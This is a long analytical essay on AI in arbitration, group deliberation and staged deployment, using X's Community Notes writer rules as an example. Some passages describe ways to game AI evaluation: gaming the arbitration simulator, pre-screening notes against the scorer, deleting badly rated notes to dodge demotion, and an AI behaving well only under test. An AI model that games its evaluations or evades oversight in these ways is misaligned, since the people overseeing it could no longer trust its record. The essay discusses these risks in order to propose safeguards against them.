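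Neither study tested the AAA's arrangement, in which an arbitrator reads the AI system's analysis and then decides. Both compared an AI system alone with a judge alone. But if judges' written reasons can omit what influenced them, as the 2016 experiment suggests, a well-reasoned award is weak evidence that the arbitrator thought the case through, and an AI system can supply the reasons in seconds.

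### One acquittal in a staged trial

In October 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school staged a trial with three AI systems, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, as the jury. They followed a transcript of the proceedings against a fictional Black teenager charged with robbery, then deliberated and acquitted him. The trial drew on a real case in which a human judge had convicted the defendant.

The trial doesn't show that the AI jury corrected an injustice, or that it let a guilty person go. Nobody has established independently whether the real defendant was guilty, and the AI systems judged a performance based on his case, not the evidence the judge had heard. They also worked from text, so they couldn't observe the witnesses.

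A single run is weak evidence even of how these three systems usually decide. A jury that would acquit in only one run out of ten could have acquitted on that day. To learn more, the law school could give the same transcript to the systems a few hundred times, change the defendant's race in half the runs, and show the performance to several human juries. Without such a comparison, the event mainly showed that AI systems can follow a trial and discuss it coherently. It also let an audience watch them do so, which may have mattered more to the law school than the verdict.

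### Rehearsing in front of the judge

AI judges can also be open to manipulation, as some were in the debate experiments when the researchers changed their instructions. The AAA's Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, could make this easier to exploit because it uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to produce a non-binding decision from one party's submissions. Lawyers can use it to find weak points in a case before they file or settle, and Dechert recommends it for a trial run of the documents.

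If the simulator shows the contractor that his claim is hopeless, he may drop it and save everyone the fees. But he could also submit five versions of his statement and file the one that does best. Suppose each version independently has a 20% chance of winning in the simulator. The chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A version that won by luck won't help him in the real case. But if it won because the system favours a certain way of presenting invoices, the advantage will carry over, and he has done by hand what the earlier sections called judge hacking.

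The clinic's reply and the human arbitrator both make this harder for him, and there is no public evidence that anyone has tried it. The AAA could test how much wording matters by giving the system the same facts in many versions and measuring how often the result changes. A system that decides cases on their merits should give nearly the same answer each time.

### When does reviewing a draft become endorsing it?

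Er wants the arbitrator to be an active editor of the draft instead of a "passive endorser". An arbitrator who changes nothing has still made a decision if they read the whole file and agreed with the draft, but not if they read only the draft. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because the award is identical in both cases.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge making bail decisions a computer-generated risk assessment in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail, and that the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. Giving a person algorithmic advice therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision than the person would make unaided.

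Overriding the advice can also do harm. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) studied Kentucky after the state began recommending release without cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Together with Stevenson's finding that Kentucky judges gradually returned to their old habits, this suggests that judges often keep deciding their own way when the advice is a score.

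An AI-drafted award may influence a judge more than a score does, because it supplies reasons and citations that the judge would otherwise have to find, and rejecting it means writing something else. Recchia and colleagues found that freelancers grew more confident in GPT-4's answers as they checked them, even when the answers were wrong. No published experiment seems to have tested arbitrators with full draft awards, so we can only guess how strongly a draft influences them.

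Judges have long worked from drafts by human assistants. In American appeals courts, law clerks often write the first version of an opinion, and few people think the clerk decided the case. But a judge normally discusses the case with the clerk beforehand and can ask afterwards why a paragraph is there. Over time, the judge also learns what each clerk tends to overlook. Arbitrators can learn an AI system's weaknesses too, provided the system stays the same long enough and someone tells them about the errors their colleagues have found.

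The promised savings put some pressure on arbitrators to shorten their review. National Law Review describes them as savings over traditional documents-only arbitration, which already has no hearing, so they can't come from dropping one. Suppose an arbitrator would ordinarily spend six hours reading the contractor's case and four hours writing the award. If the AI system does most of the writing, the arbitrator can save three hours and still read everything. But the arbitrator could also save three hours by reading the system's summaries instead of the exhibits. The AAA could then report the same saving, even though the review would be much weaker.

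The software can make careful review easier or harder. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 list two faults that the AAA had fixed. One let arbitrators move on to the award amounts before giving the required feedback on the key issues. The other let the system use its analysis of an issue for the award before that analysis was complete. The notes also list some remaining problems, including one in which the case overview may wrongly indicate that the claimant never submitted a position statement. An arbitrator who works only from the overview may miss this error, though it is obvious from the documents.

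The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the human reviewer confirmed or overturned the AI system's decision in each case. The AAA says it monitors human edits, so it should be able to supply this. But the rate of changes is hard to interpret alone. If arbitrators correct 5 drafts out of 100, those may be the only five that were wrong, or twenty may have been wrong and the arbitrators missed fifteen.

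To tell these apart, the AAA could plant errors in the drafts in some practice files and count how many the arbitrators find. It could also ask a second arbitrator to decide a sample of real cases without seeing the AI system's work. If the second arbitrator often reaches a different result from the draft while the first almost never does, the first is probably endorsing. Both checks cost money, which matters in an $18,000 case, but the AAA would need them for only a small share of cases.

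An easier safeguard is to have the arbitrator record a provisional view of each key issue before seeing the system's analysis. The arbitrator would then have to compare the two views, and the record would show any change of mind. In the present workflow, the arbitrator gives feedback after reading the analysis, and so has already seen a reason to agree with it.

### Two awards under challenge

Courts will have to decide how much an arbitrator can rely on AI, because an arbitrator who hands over the decision may not have done the job the parties appointed them to do. A 2026 decision in Canada set aside an award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes the decision as apparently novel and raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance without obvious signs like hallucinations, which are facts or citations that an AI system has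 made up.

The American case *LaPaglia v. Valve* shows the difficulty. A customer of the video game company Valve lost an arbitration and in 2025 asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write it. He cited statements in the award that he said had no basis in the evidence, and the arbitrator's remark that he had once used ChatGPT to write a short article. He also reported that ChatGPT, when asked, described a passage of the award as looking machine-written. The court dismissed the case without ruling on the AI allegation.

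None of that evidence is strong. Arbitrators made factual mistakes long before ChatGPT, and a chatbot's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is unreliable. The allegation may still be true, but a losing party usually can't get better evidence.

Unlike in the situation LaPaglia alleged, both parties who use the AI Arbitrator know about the AI system and agree to its use, so neither can complain that it was used secretly. But they agree to a preliminary decision by the AI system followed by a human arbitrator's review, so an arbitrator who signed the draft unread would break the agreement that makes the award legitimate. The platform might hold evidence of whether the arbitrator reviewed the draft, including the draft itself, the edits and perhaps the time spent on each screen. These records would be the obvious thing to request if parties ask for more disclosure about the use of AI, as National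 Law Review expects they may.

The parties' consent may also not be enough to make an award enforceable abroad. Under the New York Convention, the treaty by which most countries enforce each other's arbitral awards, a losing party could argue that arbitrators did not make the award, or that enforcing it would violate public policy. According to Mondaq, the human arbitrator's final review reduces this risk but does not remove it. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported in February that California had moved closer to prohibiting arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. In July the AI Arbitrator did not offer binding arbitration in the state.

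Courts are a weak safeguard against an arbitrator's ordinary errors. American law lets courts cancel an award for a few serious reasons, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding his powers, but generally not because he misread a contract. If the arbitrator overlooks the AI system's mistake about the clinic's email, the clinic will probably have to pay.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

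Some people would object to the AI Arbitrator even if its drafts were excellent, because they believe people have a right to have a human decide their case. One argument for this right is that an AI system only reproduces patterns in past decisions, whereas a judge can ask what ought to happen in the current case. Cox replies that human judges, too, are uncertain what they ought to do. The experiments with federal judges give this reply some support, since half the judges in the car accident case missed the legally correct answer.

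In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) also doubts that there is a general right of this kind. He argues that people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system whose errors somebody has measured and kept within acceptable limits. By that standard, the AI Arbitrator's biggest shortcoming is the missing accuracy figures.

Cox's reply answers the claim that judges know what is right and machines don't, but it is less convincing to someone who wants a decision-maker they can hold to account. An uncertain judge can admit the uncertainty, listen to the losing side again, and explain the result to them in person, and she can lose her position if she is careless. Whether this justifies a higher error rate depends on the case. Two companies disputing an invoice might happily give it up for a quicker and more accurate result, while a parent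 in a custody dispute might not.

For the contractor and the clinic, the AAA leaves the choice to the parties, and either party can insist on ordinary arbitration at the start. But consent means less when one side writes the contract. If construction firms put the AI Arbitrator into their standard terms, a homeowner may agree to it without noticing. The filing form had a smaller version of the same problem. According to the July release notes, it selected a binding award by default until the AAA changed it to make users choose.

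A right to a human decision would also have to specify what the human must do. If a signature is enough, the AI Arbitrator already satisfies the right in every case, even if the arbitrator reads only the draft. If the arbitrator must form a view of the evidence, the parties currently cannot check that this happened, because they see neither the draft nor the changes made to it. The AAA could let them see both once the award is final. That would give losing parties material for complaints, and some arbitrators would probably dislike it, but it would also give arbitrators a reason to read the exhibits.

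## What can an AI system contribute to a group's deliberation?

The sixty Mill Street residents who still disagree about parking must find a position that most of them can accept. They have no contract to consult, as the contractor and the clinic did. An AI system can mediate between them by proposing wording, join their discussion as another participant, or speak for residents who can't come. The evidence is strongest for mediation and weakest for speaking for absent people, partly because researchers have mostly checked AI representatives by asking people whether they felt well represented.

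### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. The system communicates with each member of a group privately, and the members never talk to each other. Their paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

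Suppose five residents consider whether Mill Street should lose its parking spaces. Each takes five minutes to write an opinion, typically about 65 words long. A language model drafts many group statements, and a reward model uses each resident's opinion to predict how that resident would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings, as if the residents had voted, and uses the result to choose which drafts to show them. In one trial, each group saw four statements, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026).

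The residents then rank the statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements from those criticisms. The residents rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised winner. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

Residents choose the winning statement by voting, but they see only the drafts that the system selected using predicted votes. If the reward model predicts a resident's preferences wrongly, she can still vote against the statements she is shown, but the system may have left out a draft she would have preferred.

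### How the counting rule changes the winner

Suppose the system has three drafts about parking. Statement A is to remove every space, B is to remove most but keep some for clinic visitors, and C is to have the council study the matter further. The table shows how strongly each resident agrees with each statement, from 0 to 10.

| Resident | A: remove all | B: keep some for the clinic | C: study further |
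|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 33 | 25 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The Habermas Machine can use the Schulze method, which uses only the order in which people rank the statements. It compares the statements in pairs, and one that beats all the others wins. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A wins. Under a utilitarian rule, which adds up the scores, B wins. Under a Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, only the least satisfied person's score counts, and C wins.

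Each rule has a drawback. The Schulze method does not account for how much residents 4 and 5 dislike A, or how little the other three would lose by accepting B. The utilitarian rule rewards residents who exaggerate. If resident 1 gives B a 0 instead of an 8, B's total drops to 25 and her favourite, A, wins. The Rawlsian rule lets one unhappy resident push the group towards a statement that commits nobody to anything.

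*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the rule as a transparent lever, because the people who run the system can change the rule to give minorities more weight. They can also change it to get the answer they want, so the council should publish its rule before any resident writes an opinion.

The round of criticism gives residents 4 and 5 another chance to influence the group's statement. Tessler and colleagues measured where each statement's text fell between the two sides of a group. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, the same as the minority's average share of the group, and 36% in the statements written after the criticisms.

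### What the trials of the Habermas Machine found

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The AI statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

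The human mediators were amateurs, and a professional might well have done better. Groups also couldn't criticise the human mediators' drafts and get a revision. Outside raters found the AI statements clearer and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no difference between the AI and human statements in whether they summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The AI system's speed may be more useful than its modest lead over the human mediators, since it wrote statements in seconds and people needed several minutes.

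Participants' criticisms improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. They might simply have liked a text they had worked on, so the researchers ran 50 more groups in which some of the revised statements ignored the criticisms. People preferred the statements that used the criticisms.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides can move the score by 40 points, so the average rise is about the same as one person changing sides in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set.

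In a comparison condition, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement, and their agreement didn't change. This suggests that the group statement helped, but it doesn't show that the Habermas Machine works better than conversation, because these people never talked to each other. In an exploratory analysis, groups that preferred the human mediator's statement converged similarly. The benefit may therefore come from private mediation, whoever writes the statement.

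The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, groups discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

When separate groups all shift in the same direction, they may have found the better argument, or the AI system may have nudged them that way. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which people moved, which counts against nudging but can't rule out a small effect. The assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that real assemblies normally include. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if most residents wrongly believe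 that ambulances will lose access to the clinic, the group statement may repeat the mistake.

No independent team seems to have published a replication of these experiments with human groups. The system also ran on Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old.

The groups had at most five people expressing opinions, and a city might want to include thousands. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests, as an idea to test, splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables' statements ten at a time until one remains. Residents could check their own table's statement, which is much easier than checking a summary of 1,000 opinions. But if two people at every table share an objection, it could disappear at the first step, even though 200 residents hold it.

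### Helping people who talk to each other

An AI system can also mediate while people talk directly to each other, by drawing out what each of them knows. Researchers test this by giving each member of a group different facts, so that the best choice becomes clear only if members share them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human one. The human facilitators were a weak baseline, since they brought no significant improvement over having none.

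A group needs to use facts as well as share them. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a study of 414 people, had groups choose among three candidates and compared AI help for the whole group with AI help for individual members. Help for the whole group brought out the most facts in favour of the best candidate. Groups with individual help brought out fewer, but they chose correctly in nearly every case where at least one member had seen enough to identify the best candidate. The Mill Street residents might need both kinds of help, although their parking decision has no correct answer that a researcher could score.

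### When the AI system joins as another voice

Unlike a mediator, which works with opinions people already hold, an AI discussant adds its own. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested an early example on predictions about graduate admissions. The person and the AI system each rated how much an applicant's grades, research and other qualities mattered, then discussed their differences. People who did this were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for people who saw only the AI system's prediction and an explanation of it.

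The discussion mainly helped people resist bad advice. The study deliberately used cases on which the AI system was right only half the time. People followed its wrong predictions 47% of the time after a discussion, compared with 65% without one. They also trusted it less and spent about four minutes on each decision instead of half a minute. But they were not significantly more accurate than people who had no AI help. Each person also worked alone with the AI system, so the study can't show how such a system affects a group.

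*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested that in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people. In some groups, a bot called "Alex" took part, either labelled as a moderator or unlabelled. The second experiment added groups in which Alex was openly labelled as an AI moderator or an AI participant. People in groups with the bot expressed a wider range of arguments, even when they knew it was an AI system, so the council wouldn't have to hide the bot's nature to benefit from it. But a wider range of arguments can include more bad ones, and the AI system influences which ones people hear.

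The number of AI participants may matter too. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), 127 people at Chinese universities played a game in which players gradually settle on shared descriptions of abstract shapes. The researchers varied the share of AI agents among the players from none to three quarters and concluded that agents change how a group reaches consensus.

The evidence is limited. The published percentages imply 24 players in each condition, so the condition with 75% AI agents had only six people. Agreeing on what to call a shape also has lower stakes than a decision that could take away someone's parking space. Still, a council that allows one labelled AI discussant at a table has little reason to assume that four would be harmless, especially since AI systems can out-argue trained human persuaders.

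### Speaking for people who are absent

Mediation still requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator is. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a platform where AI representatives deliberate for people, argues that human attention is now the main limit. On such a platform, a nurse who works weekends could tell an AI agent what she thinks and let it argue for her.

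In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built agents that each interview a person and then represent that person in a written discussion of a policy. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate AI system redrafts the policy after every round.

The team first tried the agents on 1,000 open-ended discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents. The "people" were characters a language model had invented to match the US population. The discussions produced interesting ideas, such as protecting agents that report other agents' misconduct. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

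Such quick agreement may be a more general weakness of language models. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) replaced the people in real group discussions with language models and found that the models reached full agreement more often than the people had. Some of those people had never posted a message, so the researchers also repeated the comparison using only the groups in which everyone had posted.

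To force real disagreement, Anthis and colleagues had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. They measured how close the final budget came to the one each represented person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences, in percentage points)

Suppose the nurse wants to divide Mill Street's budget 40, 30, 20 and 10 between four projects, and the agents settle on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

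Across 5,947 discussions between agents for invented people, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes if she had told her agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Exaggerated numbers helped less than honest ones. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and those on Mistral Large had the least. The researchers assigned the instructions, speaking order and models at random, so the differences don't simply reflect whose wishes were moderate to begin with. A resident who knows these tactics, or can pay for a better model, could gain influence without having a better argument.

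The team then brought in real people, 746 Americans who each went through three procedures. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent represented them in the discussion. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single system.

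The paper's main finding is that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation. That figure matches the questionnaire people filled in after each procedure, where agents scored 0.26 above the single system and direct participation scored 0.38 above it. The same calculation gives 58% (0.33 ÷ 0.57) for the ratings people gave when they compared all three procedures at the end, and 40% for those they gave during the discussions. For perceived fairness, the paper reports 82%, and the remaining gap between agents and direct participation was not statistically significant.

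None of these figures measures whether the agents represented people correctly. People judged that for themselves, and they generally agreed that their agent was accurate and said nothing they wouldn't have said. However, some complained of having no agency, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". An agent can repeat everything the nurse said in her interview and still give way on a point she would have defended. A stricter test would be to ask her, before she sees the discussion, how she would respond to each offer her agent received, and then count how often the agent responded the same way.

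In this experiment, even a person who participated "directly" was the only human in a group of AI agents. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans, but nobody in the study had tried the human discussion. The results therefore can't show how much a citizens' assembly would lose by replacing members with agents.

### Simulation as rehearsal

Simulated deliberation has a stronger case as a complement to citizens' assemblies than as a replacement for them. A trainee facilitator could practise on a simulated quarrel about parking before she runs a meeting of sixty residents. In an emergency, an official could simulate a rough discussion of the options in minutes and ask the affected communities to correct it within days. Organisers could also simulate an assembly beforehand to find questions that their briefing papers don't answer.

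In each of these uses, real people's responses can expose a mistake in the simulation. The risk is greater when a simulation stands in for people who are absent. If no wheelchair user attends the Mill Street assembly, a simulated one might remind the others about dropped kerbs. But it might also repeat a stereotype, and it gives the council an excuse not to find out why no wheelchair user came. Real residents may also leave the discussion with more knowledge of the issue and more trust in their neighbours, a benefit that is lost when simulations take their place.

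### Do people still give each other reasons?

Many theorists of democracy hold that a collective decision is legitimate because the people bound by it have given each other reasons. On this view, a florist who loses a vote on parking has grounds to accept the result because her neighbours had to justify it to her and listen to her reply. If an AI system finds wording that everyone can accept, the group may skip that exchange.

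At an event in 2025, the political theorist José Luis Martí asked Tessler whether the Habermas Machine helps people reach agreement through reasoned argument or only collects and polishes agreement that already exists. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler conceded that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and hoped that later designs would combine AI with traditional discussion.

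Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be arranged to produce consensus, and that a system optimising for consensus may undermine people's freedom to reason together. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that choices about training data and about how to combine opinions each build in a view of what deliberation is for. The parking example supports her point, because each of three reasonable counting rules selected a different statement.

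Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean a single shared opinion. A group statement can record that residents agree about the clinic and disagree about everything else, and people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. This reply addresses the worry about forced consensus fairly well, but not Martí's objection, because a resident can endorse a fair summary without having to justify herself to the florist.

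Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI can lower the barriers to deliberation while people still do the reasoning and make the decision. They accept that face-to-face discussion is the standard for quality, but point out that it can't include a whole population. They cite experiments in which AI systems helped without supplying opinions. In one, an AI system suggested politer phrasings during political arguments, which improved the conversations without changing people's policy views. In another, the AI system only asked people to spell out their own arguments, and their positions became less extreme.

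This reply is most convincing for help of that kind, and for translation, because the residents still have to persuade each other. It is less convincing for the Habermas Machine, where people write their reasons to a machine and read a blend of everyone's. It hardly works for agents that represent absent people, because the agents do the arguing. The nurse can approve or reject the result, but she and the florist haven't heard each other's reasons. Such an agent may still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have no say.

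The council could recover some of the lost exchange by using an AI-written statement to start a discussion. Residents who reject the statement would explain why to the others at their table, and those who support it would have to answer their objections before anyone votes.

AI can also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were reacting to a description, so some might change their minds after trying it. But if the sceptics on Mill Street stay at home, the assembly will no longer represent the street, however fairly the system treats those who come. Offering some tables with only human facilitators would give the sceptics a way to join.

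## How can participation be widened in stages, and what must people control?

A council can give an AI system a small role, such as mediating at a few tables or drafting a few permit rulings, and review its record before deciding whether to widen or narrow that role. This is staged deployment, and X's rules for AI note writers are a well-documented example. At launch, X promised that the writers "can gain and lose capabilities over time", according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*.

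The rules mainly protect volunteers' time. AI systems can write far more notes than people can rate, and Indicator warned that AI notes could lengthen an already significant backlog. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* reports that in June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, the number usually needed for Helpful status.

### Fifty test notes

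A developer who wants to run an AI writer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The writer then submits test notes, which volunteers don't rate. During this phase, which X calls the earn-in, software applies three checks to the writer's latest fifty notes.

At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a program that detects harassment and abuse. The last check uses a model called ClaimOpinion, which predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 15 of the 50 notes must score above the weakest fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 15 may score below the weakest twentieth.

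This standard is low, since a writer can pass even if nearly a third of its notes score worse than 95% of previously successful notes. None of the checks establishes whether a note is true, since a working link may lead to a page that contradicts the note. Developers can also run drafts through ClaimOpinion before submitting them, as the Community Writer does, so they could generate many drafts and submit only those that score well.

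By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun the earn-in. Of these, 32 went on to publish notes for volunteers to rate, and 19 remain active. Another 13 never submitted fifty notes, 15 passed the test but never published anything, and only five failed, all on the ClaimOpinion check. X relies much more on what happens after volunteers start rating the notes than on the test.

### Earning more scope

After the earn-in, a writer's scope depends on its hit rate:

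hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) ÷ all counted notes

The main calculation covers the last 14 days. It excludes notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so a writer isn't penalized for correcting posts that few raters see.

Suppose an AI writer has 200 counted notes, of which 30 are Helpful, 6 are Not Helpful and 164 have no verdict. Its hit rate is (30 − 6) ÷ 200 = 12%, and its Not Helpful rate is 6 ÷ 200 = 3%. The table shows which of X's four feeds of flagged posts the writer can use.

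| Feed | Posts a day | Conditions after earn-in | Open to this writer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | None | Yes |
| Large | 2,308 | 100 notes written, hit rate of at least 5%, Not Helpful rate of at most 10% | Yes |
| XL | 6,489 | Same as Large | Yes |
| XXL | 24,389 | Same as Large, plus 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the last 90 days | No, if it has only these 24 |

If the writer earned its 24 in two weeks, it would need about 58 days at the same pace to reach 100, so the XXL feed requires a longer record as well as a good one. That makes sense because fewer of the feed's posts deserve a note, so a writer has to be better at leaving posts alone.

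The hit rate also sets a daily quota. A writer with a 5% hit rate may submit 15 notes a day, one with 10% may submit 50, and one with 20% may submit 500. The writer in the example would get 110. But X also limits each writer to about five times its recent daily average, so if this writer has been averaging 15 notes a day, it can submit only about 75.

Volunteers would score poorly under this formula. Of their comparable notes, 10.4% are rated Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could submit five notes a day.

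Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the quota by ten, so developers have a strong reason to improve their notes. They have an equally strong reason to skip posts on which the two political camps are likely to disagree, even if those posts badly need a note. An accurate note that one camp rejects gets no verdict, which lowers the hit rate.

An AI writer with a higher quota still can't bypass the volunteer raters, and a bad note usually takes only a few minutes of their time, so X can use an easy entrance test. On Mill Street, the florist could lose her permit if the appeals officer signs a bad draft, so the city needs better evidence before it lets the system draft more rulings.

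### How much evidence should come before a promotion?

Suppose the city tests the drafting system on 300 past appeals, and careful reviewers find no serious error in any draft. The true error rate could still be above zero. If each draft independently has a probability p of containing a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The city can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%.

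If no case has a serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is roughly three divided by the number of cases. Fifty such cases give a bound of about 6%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. One serious error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the city would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further errors, to get back to 1%.

Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on the number of cases and the harm each error does. A writer that submits 500 notes a day would produce five seriously wrong notes a day for raters to catch. An office with 40 appeals a year would get about one wrong draft every two and a half years. But that office would take seven and a half years to collect 300 new appeals, so the city would have to test the system on old ones.

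The calculation assumes that later cases resemble the tested ones. Old appeals may concern rules that have since changed, and they won't include the kinds of dispute that a new delivery scheme creates. If the city extends the system from delivery permits to pavement cafés, the 300 clean cases provide little evidence of how it will perform on cafés, and testing should start again for those.

It also assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. An AI system that could tell a test from real work might be careful only in the test, and no number of clean test cases would reveal this. The city could reduce the risk by making test files look like live ones and having someone recheck a random sample of live rulings without warning.

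Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without an error. If the supplier tries twenty such systems, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. The city should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tested, and discount an error-free result that came after many failures. X's earn-in has the same weakness, because it counts only the latest fifty notes.

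A system may also change after it has been promoted. On X, the record belongs to an account, and SpaceXAI's team acknowledges that AI writers may change over time or combine several writing behaviours in one account. A developer could presumably replace the model behind an account and keep the account's quota until the new model's notes received bad ratings. That may be tolerable for notes, but in the permit office a new version should return to the previous stage until it has passed the same test.

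### Taking scope away

X demotes writers much faster than it promotes them. If three of a writer's last five notes with a verdict are Not Helpful, its limit drops to five notes a day, regardless of its hit rate. If eight of the last ten are Not Helpful, the limit drops to two a day. A writer also loses access to the wider feeds if it no longer meets the conditions for using them.

The writer in the example has 36 verdicts, six of them Not Helpful. If its quality stays the same and verdicts are independent, any five verdicts have about a 3.5% chance of including at least three Not Helpful ones, so even a decent writer will trip this brake now and then. That seems acceptable, because a decent writer only loses some output and can recover with its next few verdicts, while a writer that has really got worse could waste a lot of volunteers' time.

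An AI writer may be able to avoid the brake by deleting badly rated notes early. The brake counts only notes with a Helpful or Not Helpful verdict, and a note generally needs at least five ratings to become Not Helpful. The Community Writer can delete a note after three. Deleted notes still lower its hit rate, because they stay in the total, but they don't seem to count towards the brake. Only writers with 100 net Helpful notes in 90 days get the live ratings that make early deletion easy, so the writers with the widest scope are also best placed to avoid sudden demotion. X could fix this by counting a deletion after bad ratings as a bad verdict. SpaceXAI's team already puts deleted and Not Helpful notes in the same "low quality" category when it evaluates writers.

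For the permit office, the council should write down in advance what counts as a serious error and what will happen after one. After a single serious error in a live case, for example, the officer might go back to deciding each appeal herself before she opens the draft. The council must be able to order this without the supplier's agreement.

The council also needs staff who can still do the work. McClune's (2026) opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you* describes companies that let senior staff go, then rehired them as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that had replaced them. If nobody in the permit office can still write a ruling, the council can no longer demote the system.

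### What people must keep

As an AI system's role grows, people need to keep control of seven things. Losing any one of them causes a different failure.

| People control | What they decide | Failure this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Which systems may take part, and on what evidence | A supplier sets the scope of its own untested system |
| Labelling | How to mark what an AI system wrote | People mistake generated text for a neighbour's experience |
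| Consent | Whether to enter a process that uses AI | People become subjects of a procedure they would have refused |
| Final decision | The outcome | A draft takes effect because nobody stopped it |
| Appeal | Whether somebody new examines the case | An error that the first reviewer missed becomes permanent |
| Records | What to keep of the inputs, drafts and changes | Nobody can explain a bad decision or check whether a promotion was justified |
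| Reach | Which accounts, tools and networks the system can use | The system acts on the outside world instead of contributing to the forum |

Admission on X is less independent than it looks, because SpaceXAI's staff set the thresholds and also run the largest AI writer. Their writer has to follow the same rules as everyone else's, and outsiders can at least criticise the formulas, which are public. A council that buys a drafting system should not let the supplier set the pass mark.

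An appeal helps only if the second person can reach a different view. If the florist appeals again and the next officer starts from the same AI draft, both officers may miss the same mistake, so the second officer should start from the file instead.

People can easily overlook the reach of a system that seems only to write. During tests in the UK in July 2026, AI agents took actions online that nobody had authorised. X gives AI writers a fairly narrow channel through which they can request posts, evaluate a draft, submit or delete a note, and read a note's status and ratings. The city could similarly let its drafting system read the permit rules and the florist's file but not send emails, post online or change the permit register. Web searches also need some care because a query can reveal details from a confidential file.

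### What went wrong on Reddit

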